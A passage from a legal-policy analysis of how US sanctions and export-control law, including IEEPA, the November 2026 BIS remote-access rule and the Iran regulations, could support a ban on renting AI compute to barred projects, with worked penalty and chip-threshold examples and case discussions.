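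The fixed sum makes overcaution worse for small sales. It exceeds twice the transaction value for any sale below $188,850. Take the self-service account with eight chips, which costs $11,520 for 30 days. Its maximum penalty is $377,700, about 33 times the price. If the barred project opened 125 such accounts under false names and OFAC treated each as a separate violation, the maximum would be:

125 × $377,700 = $47,212,500

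If the firm rented out the same 1,000 chips as one cluster for a month, the maximum fine would be $2,880,000. The maximum for the automated sales would be about 16 times higher, even though the firm had the least chance of noticing anything in those sales. OFAC would be unlikely to ask for that much, but a cautious firm might still close its self-service business to foreigners.

The criminal penalties have the opposite weakness because they reach too few people. TRAC, a research center at Syracuse University that collects federal enforcement data, counted 10 prosecutions and 12 convictions under section 1705 in the first half of fiscal 2026. These low numbers don't prove that the willfulness standard is too demanding, since prosecutors may choose other charges, such as smuggling, or find few cases. But in the successful cases described above, the defendants had been warned or had concealed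 what they were doing, and the Iran embargo was decades old and widely known. The first people charged under a new compute ban could more plausibly claim ignorance.

Willfulness can also be hard to prove against a large company, because the account manager may know who is using the cluster while only the legal department knows that the user is on a list. A prosecutor will want to find one person who knew both.

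A compute law should probably copy IEEPA's fines with some changes. It could give a complete defense to firms that carried out specified checks, and drop the fixed sum for small automated sales. For the felony, knowledge of the customer's identity, as in section 2339B, seems a better standard than willfulness, because it would cover a manager who knows she is serving the barred project but has not asked whether that is legal. Congress could reserve the longest sentences for people who also knew they were breaking the law.

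### What IEEPA cannot cover

IEEPA lets the president regulate transactions only after he declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat whose source is wholly or substantially outside the United States. A foreign country or national must also have an interest in the property involved, so the act gives him no general power over supply.

If a US cloud firm rents chips to a Texas reseller for a California laboratory, and Americans own all three, there is no foreign interest and IEEPA does not apply. IEEPA can still reach a US organization with close foreign ties, as it did the Oregon branch of Al Haramain. The hardest case would be an American project that rented chips through a reseller in Singapore. The reseller's contract would supply a foreign interest, but the government would struggle to show that a threat from a California laboratory had its source substantially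 abroad.

A ban under IEEPA also depends on the emergency continuing. The emergency that President Clinton declared over Iran in 1995 was still in effect when the Eleventh Circuit ruled in 2025. But a later president could end an emergency over foreign AI projects, and IEEPA would then preserve existing bans only for property involved in certain claims. This makes IEEPA a weak basis for an international agreement meant to last for decades.

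In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that IEEPA's power to "regulate" importation does not include the power to impose tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Chief Justice Roberts noted that no earlier president had claimed such a power (SCOTUSblog, *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs*, 2026). The ruling leaves bans intact. According to a dissent quoted in The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda*, nobody in the case disputed the president's power to impose quotas or total embargoes in an emergency. An order against renting chips to a foreign project would therefore be an established use of the Act, but a president who tried to tax such rentals under IEEPA would probably lose in court.

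Congress can apply section 1705's penalties without IEEPA's limits. The investment ban in S. 321 attaches those penalties to its own prohibition, which does not require a declared emergency. A compute law written the same way could also cover the Texas reseller and the California laboratory.

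## The November 2026 US rule on renting out advanced chips

An IEEPA order can forbid a service directly, but export-control law regulates goods, software and technology, which for years kept cloud rentals outside it. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in January 2009 that the EAR did not apply to a firm providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud, and it reaffirmed that advice in 2014. BIS also took the view that a foreign customer could remotely run a program hosted on US servers without causing an export, as long as the customer could not download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

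A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is a large exception to that advice. It restricts supplying D:5 companies with computing power from data centers outside the United States. D:5 companies are those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under US arms embargo, such as China. The rule appears to be the closest thing in US law to a ban on supplying compute.

### Weapons, military intelligence and the May 2025 guidance

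BIS already had some control over services through section 744.6 of the EAR, which requires US persons (US citizens, US companies and anyone in the United States) to get a license before supporting certain foreign weapons programs and military-intelligence users. A service can count as support even if the US person exports nothing.

In May 2025 BIS applied this control, and related ones on exports, to AI training in the cloud. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) described three activities that might need a license:

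- exporting advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train AI models for D:5 companies;
- transferring chips that a cloud provider already has, by changing their use or user, so that they train such models;
- support or services by a US person that may assist such training.

The license requirement applied only if the provider knew that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A US cloud firm that knew it was renting to a Beijing laboratory, but believed the laboratory was building a shopping assistant, would have had a good argument that it needed no license. Like section 2339A, the guidance is weak because a cloud firm often can't tell what a model is for. The guidance also covered only training, so it did not clearly apply to renting chips to run a finished model. BIS did warn foreign cloud providers that, even if they had broken no rule,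 it could put them on its Entity List, which restricts their access to US goods.

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced US chips rented them abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), an October 2023 rule restricted exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention computing power delivered as a service. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of US AI chips. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that Megaspeed, which US agencies are now investigating, used some of the chips in Southeast Asia to serve Chinese customers.

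### What section 744.24 covers

The new control is section 744.24 of the EAR. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a person needs a license to export, reexport or transfer an item within a foreign country if:

- the item is an advanced AI chip, a computer or server containing one, or related software or technology;
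- it is going to a data center that provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for D:5 companies;
- the person has "knowledge" of this at the time.

The D:5 group has 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). The rule also covers foreign-made servers. The EAR normally exempt some foreign products that contain only a small share of US-controlled parts, but according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers who know of the forbidden use can't rely on that exemption here. BIS will consider license applications case by case, so the rule is not an absolute ban.

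The restriction continues after the sale. Suppose a data center in Malaysia lawfully bought its chips in 2025 and served only local banks. If it begins renting more than 12 million TPP to D:5 companies, BIS treats the change of use as a new "transfer (in-country)". The data center's owner, its operator or another party making the transfer then needs a license, even if it had no part in importing the chips. A seller that ships without a license after the rule took effect must warn the buyer about this, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A compute law would also need to cover changes of use, because a data center can change customers many times during the life of a chip.

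BIS also wants to cover indirect supply. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule extends to a customer outside the D:5 group that trains models for a D:5 company or provides models to one. Read literally, the rule could cover a French developer that rents a large cluster in Norway and sells its chatbot to a bank in Shanghai. BIS may not intend to go that far, but a cautious data center operator might ask the French developer for its customer list.

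The rule sorts customers by the location of their headquarters, much as S. 321 does, and has no list of barred projects. A small animation studio in Beijing counts toward the limit even though nobody objects to its work, but a dangerous project based in Toronto does not. BIS can also notify an individual company that it needs a license for specified items, but only if BIS sees an unacceptable risk that those items will end up in the restricted use. BIS therefore could not use this power against the Toronto project unless the project was working for a D:5 company.

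### What 12 million TPP amounts to

TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. (The formal definition counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations.) The National Law Review's commentators rate an H100 at 15,832 TPP, so the limit falls between 757 and 758 chips:

757 × 15,832 = 11,984,824

758 × 15,832 = 12,000,656

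It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. By the same estimates, 223 of Nvidia's B300 chips or 334 of its B200s would reach it, so five racks of 72 B200s are enough.

The limit is low compared with what the largest training runs need. Dividing the H100 cluster's TPP by 16 gives its peak speed in 16-bit operations, the format often used for training. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At peak speed, 758 H100s would take about four years to perform that many:

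12,000,656 ÷ 16 = about 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷

10²⁶ ÷ (7.5 × 10¹⁷) = about 133 million seconds, or 4.2 years

No real training run keeps every chip at peak speed. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, the rate assumed earlier for the running example, the same cluster would need more than ten years to finish. Finishing in 180 days would take about 16,000 chips, or 21 times the limit.

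One advantage of a limit this low is that it makes a very large training run hard to split. A D:5 developer that wanted 16,000 H100s without any supplier exceeding the limit would need at least 22 separate data centers, each with no other D:5 customers. Training one model across all of them would also be slow and technically difficult.

BIS anticipated that a company might split chips across its own network. It adds up the chips in "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a single pool, even if the link is only digital. The rule is less clear when the customer creates the link. Suppose a developer rents 700 H100s from each of two rival cloud firms and writes its own software to combine them. Each firm supplies 11,082,400 TPP, which is under the limit, and might not know about the other. BIS could argue that the sites now work as one pool, but it would have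 trouble proving that either firm knew this.

The limit appears to apply to a data center's total supply to D:5 companies rather than to each customer. If a hundred Chinese start-ups each rented eight H100s from one data center, they would together receive 12,665,600 TPP, and the supplier would need a license even though none of them could train a large model. The limit also doesn't depend on how long the chips are rented. At the same assumed rate, 757 H100s rented for two years could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations without exceeding it. Twice as many chips rented for a day would exceed it but perform less than a hundredth as many operations. A law aimed at large training runs should count total operations as well as capacity.

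### What a supplier must know and ask

Section 772.1 of the EAR defines "knowledge" broadly, to include awareness of a high probability. BIS can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or willfully avoided learning them. The section also lists "reason to know" as a variant of knowledge. This leaves some doubt about whether a firm has knowledge if its order file contains the barred project's email domain but its staff never noticed it. BIS could argue that the firm had reason to know, and the firm could reply that nobody was aware.

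BIS helps sellers apply this standard by publishing "red flags", or warning signs, such as a buyer who won't say what the goods are for, whose business doesn't fit the order, or who offers cash for something expensive that companies normally finance. A seller that sees a red flag has to resolve it before going ahead. If there are no red flags, BIS's general guidance doesn't require the seller to check what the customer says, but the seller may not "self-blind", for example by telling its sales staff to avoid the subject.

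Section 744.24 goes further by requiring hardware sellers to ask questions even if nothing looks wrong. A server maker that wants to show it lacked knowledge is expected to get the foreign data center's customer checks and be able to give them to BIS. Those checks must cover whether people or companies in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any of the data center's customers. If the data center won't or can't answer, that is a red flag that "presumptively" gives the server maker knowledge. The server maker then has to resolve the doubt, get a license or give up the sale.

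This presumption is stricter than the willful-blindness test in *Global-Tech*, because the data center's silence can trigger it even if the seller did nothing to avoid the truth. A seller therefore gains nothing when its customers withhold information, and a data center that wants more chips has a strong reason to know who its own customers are. The burden falls partly on customers with legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as a drug company that doesn't want chip sellers to learn where it does its research.

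The prescribed ownership check may still miss the project that uses the chips. In the running example, the data center's customer is a reseller. If Singaporeans own the reseller, the check will find nothing, even though the reseller passes every chip to a project in Beijing. The rule covers indirect access, so the supply needs a license if the supplier has knowledge of that access. But the supplier would have to learn of it some other way, such as from a support call or an unusual payment. A compute law could close this gap by requiring resellers to identify their own customers and treating a refusal as a red flag for the cloud firm as well as for the chip seller.

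### The running example with a customer in Beijing

Suppose the barred project is a Beijing laboratory. The cloud firm's 1,000 H100s supply 15,832,000 TPP, about 32 percent over the limit. The table shows how section 744.24 would probably apply if the rental began after the rule took effect and the data center had no other D:5 customers.

| Version of the rental | Does the cloud firm need a license? |
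|---|---|
| The chips are in Malaysia, and staff know that the reseller is serving the laboratory | Yes |
| The chips are in Malaysia, and the reseller tells a convincing lie | No, because the firm lacks knowledge |
| The chips are in Malaysia, and the reseller refuses to say who will use them | Probably, unless the firm resolves the red flag |
| The cloud firm rents out only 700 chips | No, because the supply is under the limit |
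| The chips are in Virginia | No |

The third answer is the least certain, because the presumption about silence concerns a data center that refuses to answer a hardware seller. When a reseller refuses to answer a cloud firm, BIS might have to rely on its general rules about red flags instead.

**Penalties.** ECRA makes a willful violation a crime. The maximum criminal penalty, as under IEEPA, is a $1 million fine and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty is the greater of $300,000, before inflation adjustments, or twice the value of the transaction. BIS can also take away a company's right to export.

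Section 744.24 requires a license only if the supplier has knowledge, so even a civil penalty would depend on knowledge. In this respect, the rule resembles the Iran sanctions regulations more than the 2014 Russia order, under which a firm could be fined even if it had been deceived. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors would also have to prove willfulness. The presumption about silence probably wouldn't be enough by itself, because due process limits the use of presumptions to prove a defendant's state of mind.

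It is unclear how BIS would value an illegal rental. If the transaction is the $8.64 million contract, the maximum civil penalty is twice that, $17.28 million. But BIS's theory is that the cloud firm has transferred the chips themselves. At the price in the smuggling case Liu described, 1,000 chips with servers cost about $50 million, which would allow a penalty of about $100 million. A firm could fairly answer that it sold six months' use and kept the machines. A compute statute should specify which value determines the maximum penalty.

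Data centers that were already supplying a "significant volume" of computing power to D:5 companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define "significant volume" for this purpose, but suggests it may be reasonable to assume the term includes anything above 12 million TPP.

Nscale's deal with ByteDance's subsidiary shows what is at stake. Its 2,304 B200 chips in Norway supply about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the limit:

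2,304 × 36,000 = 82,944,000

If the service was still running when BIS published the rule, Nscale would apparently need a license to continue it, unless ByteDance used the chips only for a qualifying recommender system, such as one that ranks videos. A data center operator that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions". This threat to its supply of new chips could matter more to a growing cloud firm than a fine. But WilmerHale points out that BIS did not identify which prohibition the 90-day licenses would lift, so it may be unclear what offense an operator would commit by continuing without one.

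### Whether Congress gave BIS this power

WilmerHale also questions whether ECRA authorizes every part of the rule. The statute gives BIS power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. BIS argues that a chip abroad remains a controlled item, and that a data center changes the chip's end use when it begins to serve a D:5 company. BIS has long treated a change in end use or end user as a transfer, and it calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls".

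The opposing argument is that nothing has happened to the chip, since the same operator still keeps it in the same rack and rents it out, and only the remote customer has changed. BIS's 2009 advice reflected that view. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority to remote access through cloud services, apparently because it thought the law needed to change. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced the bill, told Congress that "physical export controls" do not apply to remote access, according to The Korea Times.

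The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. It will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. A pending bill is weak evidence of what existing law means, since its supporters may have wanted only to remove doubt. BIS's change of position is more damaging. Federal courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes in 2024, and they may be especially skeptical of a reading that contradicts the agency's earlier advice.

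The rule is easier to defend in court when a US company ships new servers to a data center that it knows will serve a Chinese laboratory, because the servers leave the country and BIS has conditioned exports on their intended use for decades. The rule is more vulnerable when a foreign operator already has its chips and only changes customers. If a court struck down that part, BIS could still stop the next shipment to the operator, but it couldn't punish the rental, which is the main thing a supply crime would need to punish.

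The question may stay open for some time. ECRA exempts BIS's work from the usual federal law on challenging agency rules, so a company may be unable to challenge this one until BIS tries to penalize it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement between agencies. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the rule, and BIS does not appear to have published further guidance. Congress could settle the main dispute by stating that providing remote access to a chip counts as supplying it.

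### Whether majority customers were already off limits

The October 2023 rule on exports "for an entity" headquartered in China or another D:5 country is now section 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR. In the introduction to the new rule, BIS says this control was "never" limited to shipments that such a company received or used on site, and that it also covered chips for a data center if the company remotely used more than half of the center's computing power. BIS told companies that had violated the control to report themselves.

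Commentators in the National Law Review mocked this as a retroactive ban, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable". BIS has a reasonable case if a Malaysian company buys 5,000 chips to fill a building for a single Chinese customer, since it is natural to say that the company bought them for that customer. The case is much weaker if a data center has forty customers and rents 51 percent of its capacity to one Chinese firm, because the word "for" doesn't suggest a 50 percent threshold.

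Exxon's victory over OFAC would help a company accused under this theory, because BIS's public statements gave little warning of the theory. In 2024 those statements still included the 2009 advice on renting out capacity. The May 2025 guidance specifically covered cloud providers training models for Chinese companies, but it tied the license requirement to weapons and military intelligence and didn't mention a 50 percent test. A criminal case over rentals in those years would be even harder to win, because prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant knew a rental was illegal when BIS had publicly suggested it was legal.

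The 50 percent test will remain relevant because it can apply to suppliers below the new limit. A data center with 100 H100s that rents 60 of them to a Chinese company supplies only 949,920 TPP, about 8 percent of 12 million. BIS would still say that chips bought for that data center needed a license. A data center with 20,000 H100s could rent 1,000 to the same company and exceed the new limit while staying far below 50 percent. Nvidia appears to take the 50 percent line seriously. According to ABP Live, CNBC reported that the company had indicated it would not sell to customers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies.

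### Data centers inside the United States

The simplest way to avoid section 744.24 is to rent chips in the United States. The EAR define an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country, and a chip installed in Virginia has not been exported. The National Law Review's commentators conclude that the rule's text does not cover computing power rented from a US facility. The rule would therefore allow the Beijing laboratory in the example to rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia, but its supplier would need a license to provide the same chips in Malaysia.

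Other laws still apply in Virginia. Section 744.6 forbids US persons to support certain weapons and military-intelligence uses without a license, and OFAC can block a particular laboratory. US investigators can also serve a warrant on a domestic data center much more easily than on a foreign one. But none of this stops an ordinary Chinese AI company from training a large model in the United States if the company is not on any list and its supplier knows of no military purpose.

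Some members of Congress want to deal with domestic cloud services separately. In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud firms voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, later praised the BIS rule for closing "dangerous export control loopholes" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Voluntary reporting would help firms that want to cooperate, but a firm could say nothing to keep a profitable customer. A supply crime would have to cover rentals in the United States directly. Congress could do that by defining the offense as providing computing power to a barred project, wherever the chips are.

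## Liability of brokers, resellers and others who arrange the deal

BIS's remote-access rule applies to people who export or transfer chips. Sanctions regulations also cover many people who never own or ship anything, such as the broker who finds a customer or the bank that finances the sale. The Iran embargo, set out in the *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (eCFR, 2012), is a useful model. It covers services that anyone performs in the United States, or that a US person performs abroad, if someone in Iran receives the benefit. A similar ban for barred projects would cover a cluster in Virginia, which section 744.24 leaves out. The regulations also forbid leasing Iran capacity on satellite or ground networks to transmit data, which is close to renting out compute.

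### Helping with somebody else's deal

Section 560.208 of the regulations forbids a US person to "approve, finance, facilitate, or guarantee" a foreigner's transaction if the regulations would forbid an American to carry it out. If a Malaysian company that the embargo doesn't cover rents servers to a customer in Tehran, an American who lends it the money for that deal breaks US law, even though the company does not.

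Section 560.417 gives examples. A US person facilitates a forbidden deal by:

- changing its own procedures, or a foreign affiliate's, so that the affiliate can take on a specific Iranian deal without the US approval it previously needed;
- referring an Iranian order or request for bids to a foreigner because the US person can't accept it;
- changing an affiliate's procedures with the specific purpose of facilitating forbidden deals.

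Suppose the cloud firm's headquarters must approve any rental of more than 500 chips by its Singapore subsidiary. Under a similar rule, headquarters would be facilitating if it raised the limit to 1,500 so that the subsidiary could rent 1,000 chips to a barred project. The wording doesn't seem to require that the subsidiary sign the contract. A salesperson who turned the project away but forwarded its request to a friend at a cloud company in Dubai would have made a forbidden referral, even without a commission.

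Sections 560.208 and 560.417 don't define what falls outside facilitation, but OFAC's Sudan regulations, which it removed in 2018, excluded purely clerical or reporting work that did not further trade with Sudan. A US parent company could report on its subsidiary's Sudanese sales but could not finance or insure them. Under that approach, an accountant who adds the Singapore subsidiary's revenue to the group's accounts would not count as a facilitator, but a credit officer who approves the barred project's payment terms would.

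### Evasion and causing a violation

Section 560.203 separately forbids transactions that evade or avoid the embargo, are meant to do so, or cause someone else to violate it. These bans target parties like the reseller that lies to the cloud firm.

A reseller violates the ban on causing a violation only if somebody commits the underlying violation. Where the underlying rule requires knowledge or reason to know, as the Iran rule on third-country sales does, a cloud firm that believes a convincing lie commits no violation, and the reseller can argue that it caused none. The ban on evasion still covers the reseller, because acting with the purpose of evading the rule is enough for liability. The problem doesn't arise under a blocking order with no knowledge requirement, because the deceived cloud firm still commits a violation.

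The word "avoids" is too broad for a compute law. A cloud firm that rents out 700 chips instead of 1,000 to stay under a limit has avoided the limit in the ordinary sense, but that is what the law is meant to make it do. A statute could instead forbid deceiving a supplier about the end user or splitting one order to hide its size.

### Epsilon and the distributor in Dubai

In *Epsilon Electronics, Inc. v. United States Department of the Treasury* (Griffith and Silberman, 2017), the D.C. Circuit considered how much an exporter must find out about its distributor. Epsilon, a California wholesaler of car audio and video equipment, sent Asra International in Dubai 39 shipments worth about $3.4 million between 2008 and 2012. OFAC fined it $4,073,000. Epsilon denied knowing that the goods were meant for Iran and argued that OFAC had to prove they arrived there.

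The court held that OFAC did not need to prove this. The violation was complete once Epsilon shipped the goods with reason to know that Asra specifically intended to send them on to Iran. For the first 34 shipments, the main evidence was Asra's public website, which described its success in the Iranian market and listed only dealers in Iran. Epsilon had evidently seen the site, because it had copied photographs from it into an "Iran" gallery on its own website. The judges reviewed OFAC's findings leniently, requiring only "more than a scintilla" of evidence.

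For the last five shipments, however, Epsilon might have believed that the goods were for a shop in Dubai, because emails from an Asra manager discussed opening one. OFAC had not adequately explained why it rejected the emails, so the court sent the findings on those shipments back to OFAC, along with the whole penalty calculation. OFAC had set a base penalty of $1.25 million for the five shipments, which were worth $35,629 in total. It later rescinded its penalty notice, according to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for July 25, 2014* (2014), and settled the case for $1.5 million, as Orrick's *OFAC reaches $1.5 million settlement with electronics company* (2018) reported.

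By analogy, a cloud firm could violate a compute ban as soon as it gave the reseller access, before the barred project logged in. Judge Silberman, who dissented in part, objected that the majority's reading would make an exporter in Omaha liable for sending goods to a relative in Chicago for shipment to Iran, even if the relative decided not to ship them. A cloud firm could likewise be liable even if its reseller decided at the last minute not to supply the barred project.

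Epsilon also claimed an "inventory exception" for goods that join a distributor's general stock. Cloud firms would probably make the same argument about resellers that pool their chips. The court found no such exception, but it held that liability requires reason to know that the goods were "specifically intended" for Iran. It left open whether knowing that a distributor deals mostly with Iran would be enough. If a reseller has forty customers and one is barred, the cloud firm should be safe from liability unless something connects its chips to that customer. The barred project's email domain in the order file could be such a connection, even if nobody noticed it.

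### A lecture in Pyongyang

The prosecution of Virgil Griffith tested what counts as a service. Griffith was an American researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. He spoke at a cryptocurrency conference in North Korea in April 2019, although the State Department had refused him permission to travel. He had earlier texted a colleague that setting up part of the network in North Korea would help it get around sanctions. Prosecutors charged him under IEEPA with conspiring to provide services to North Korea.

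Griffith argued that he had provided no service because nobody paid him, quoting a definition from the Second Circuit's 2004 *Homa* decision that mentions a fee. In *United States of America v. Virgil Griffith* (Castel, 2021), the trial judge rejected this argument because the Second Circuit had ruled in *United States v. Banki* (2012) that a service need not involve a fee. A cloud firm that let a barred project use idle chips for free would therefore still be providing a service.

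Griffith's other argument relied on IEEPA's exemption for information. OFAC limits the exemption to material that is already complete, and another appeals court had distinguished "bespoke" material from material that circulates widely. Griffith said his audience could have found everything in his talk through Google. The government replied that he had drawn diagrams on a whiteboard and answered questions. Castel left that dispute for a jury, noting that the alleged conspiracy went well beyond the lecture. By analogy, the exemption would cover publishing a general manual on connecting chips but not fixing a barred project's own network. However, Castel deferred to OFAC's reading of the exemption, and courts would now have to interpret the statute themselves.

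Griffith pleaded guilty, so no jury decided whether the lecture was a service. He was sentenced to 63 months in prison and fined $100,000, according to the Southern District of New York U.S. Attorney's Office's *United States Citizen Who Conspired To Assist North Korea In Evading Sanctions*. Castel later reduced the sentence to 56 months, crypto.news reported. The Justice Department said Griffith had also tried to introduce the North Koreans to other cryptocurrency service providers, which is close to what a compute broker does. Prosecutors also charged the conference's alleged organizers, a Spaniard and a Briton, according to the Justice Department's *Two European Citizens Charged for Conspiring with a U.S. Citizen*.

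### An investment manager and three hosting firms

OFAC also fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture-capital firm, $215,988,868 in June 2025, mainly for continuing to manage a client's investment after the United States sanctioned him in 2018. According to OFAC, GVA knowingly managed the investment for Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian billionaire, while dealing with his nephew as his proxy. It also failed to comply fully with a subpoena. OFAC described investment managers as gatekeepers. A company that operates a cluster for a client would be in a similar position if the client were sanctioned and a relative or a shell company took over the contract.

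The Treasury can also put the supplier itself on a sanctions list. In 2025 it did this to three Russian "bulletproof" hosting firms, which rent servers and internet addresses to criminals and ignore complaints. It listed Zservers in February for serving users of the LockBit ransomware, Aeza Group in July for hosting ransomware and data-stealing software, and Media Land in November for serving several ransomware groups. Australia and Britain joined the actions against Zservers and Media Land.

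The Treasury can put a supplier on its sanctions list without a trial. The grounds can be broad. The Iran regulations, for example, let it block anyone it finds has given "technological support" to Iran's central bank. Once a hosting firm is on the list, US companies can no longer sell it chips, rent it space or process its payments. This makes listing useful against a reseller that US prosecutors can't arrest.

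The hosting cases are a weaker precedent for listing an ordinary cloud firm that misses a warning sign, because serving criminals was central to these firms' business. They also illustrate the problem of renamed companies. In November the Treasury listed Hypercore, a British company that it called a front for Aeza, less than five months after listing Aeza itself.

### The reseller, the marketplace, the lender and the landlord

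Suppose the government bans supplying the foreign barred project and copies the Iran regulations' rules on services, brokers and facilitation. The reseller in the running example supplies the project directly, so if the ban applies to the reseller, prosecutors would not need to charge it with facilitation. If the reseller is a foreign company outside the main ban, prosecutors could instead charge it with evasion or with causing the cloud firm's violation, subject to the limits on the law's reach abroad.

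A marketplace that matches spare chips with renters is harder to classify. The Iran regulations treat brokering as a service, and a US broker may not arrange a supply to Iran "from whatever source". A US marketplace could therefore break a similar compute ban by matching a barred project with chips in Malaysia that no American owns. It would have a better defense if it only published a list of cloud firms and played no part in the deals. Setting prices, collecting payments and taking a commission would all make it look like a broker.

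The marketplace's fine could be far larger than its earnings. Suppose it takes a 5 percent commission on the $8.64 million rental:

$8,640,000 × 0.05 = $432,000

The maximum civil penalty would be $17.28 million, or 40 times the commission, if it were based on the rental, and $864,000 if it were based on the marketplace's own service. IEEPA refers to the transaction that is "the basis of the violation", which could be read to mean either. The smaller amount seems fairer for a broker that was careless rather than dishonest.

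A lender's liability depends on what the loan is for. The Iran regulations give the example of a US person who extends credit to a foreign firm "specifically to enable" it to make goods for Iran. A loan to pay for the barred project's cluster would fit that example, but a general loan to the reseller might not. The definition of credit also includes drawdowns on existing credit lines, so a lender that learned about the project after signing might have to refuse the next drawdown. Macquarie's agreement with Nscale shows how a lender could learn about it, because a lender that requires reports of suspicious computing may receive the information that makes it liable.

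A colocation landlord provides space, power and cooling for someone else's machines. The Iran regulations cover services that go into another service if the supplier has reason to know that the final service is "exclusively or predominantly" for Iran. Suppose the cloud firm keeps 5,000 chips in a rented hall and 1,000 of them, or 20 percent, serve the project. The landlord would probably be safe under this rule. If the hall held only the project's 1,000 chips, the landlord could be liable once it had reason to know who was using them. A blocking order would be stricter, because the project's share of the hall wouldn't matter.

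If the project owned the machines and the government blocked its property, the landlord couldn't return them or accept new money from the project without permission. Under the Iran regulations, nobody may use blocked funds to pay for storing the machines. OFAC can allow a sale, with the proceeds going into a blocked account, but the landlord might have a hall full of idle machines until then.

### Limiting what counts as facilitation

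Read literally, a ban on facilitating a rental could cover selling electricity to the data center, recruiting its engineers or processing its payroll. Section 560.208 sets no minimum contribution and does not mention knowledge. OFAC is unlikely to pursue an electric company for supplying a building with one barred tenant, but the company would be relying on OFAC's restraint. The broad wording does make evasion harder, because if the law banned only "brokering", a broker could call itself a consultant and charge for advice.

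A compute law could keep the broad list of roles and narrow the ban in other ways. It could cover only helpers who know that the deal will supply a barred project. It could also copy the "specifically to enable" test for loans, but that would let a lender make a general loan to a reseller that it knows serves the project. A better test might be whether the lender knows that its money will pay for the forbidden rental.

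One of OFAC's Ukraine-related rules also limits facilitation, banning help with a foreigner's deal only if the deal would violate one of three named sections, according to CustomsMobile's *Prohibited facilitation*. A compute law could similarly tie facilitation to the ban on supplying barred projects, so that nobody committed a crime by helping a customer whose only violation was filing a report late.

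The following wording, written for illustration, combines these limits:

> No person may broker, finance, guarantee or approve a supply of compute, or refer a customer to another supplier, knowing that the supply is for a barred project. Clerical work, reporting and legal advice on complying with this law are not violations.

For civil fines, Congress could replace "knowing" with "knowing or having reason to know", the standard in *Epsilon*. That would cover a marketplace that ignored the project's name in its own records. It would also put more pressure on lenders and landlords to investigate customers whose work they can't see. The lower standard would therefore be easier to justify for brokers and resellers, who deal with the user or choose who gets the chips.

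## Reaching providers outside the United States

The bans on brokering and facilitation apply mainly to US persons, but a barred project may rent from a provider that has never had an office in the United States. Suppose the cloud firm in the running example is Malaysian, keeps its 1,000 chips near Kuala Lumpur and knowingly rents them to a foreign project that the US government has listed. US law can still apply if the rental has some connection to the United States, such as an American employee, a dollar payment or a chip made with American tools. Without such a connection, the government has to rely mostly on threatening to cut off the provider's access to US banks, customers and suppliers.

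### Americans abroad, dollar payments and chips

US sanctions apply to US persons abroad, a term that in most programs covers citizens, permanent residents, and the foreign branches of US companies. According to the Justice Department, Virgil Griffith was living in Singapore when he lectured on cryptocurrency in Pyongyang, but the North Korea sanctions still applied to him because he was a US citizen. Under a similar rule for computing power, an American sales manager in Kuala Lumpur who signed a rental to a barred AI project could commit a crime even if her Malaysian employer did not.

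A foreign subsidiary is a separate company, and most sanctions programs do not bind it. The Iran program is an exception. It forbids foreign companies that Americans own or control from knowingly dealing with Iran, and it makes the US parent liable for the civil penalty. A compute law would need a similar rule. Otherwise, an American cloud company could let its Singapore subsidiary serve barred projects as long as the parent took no part in the deals.

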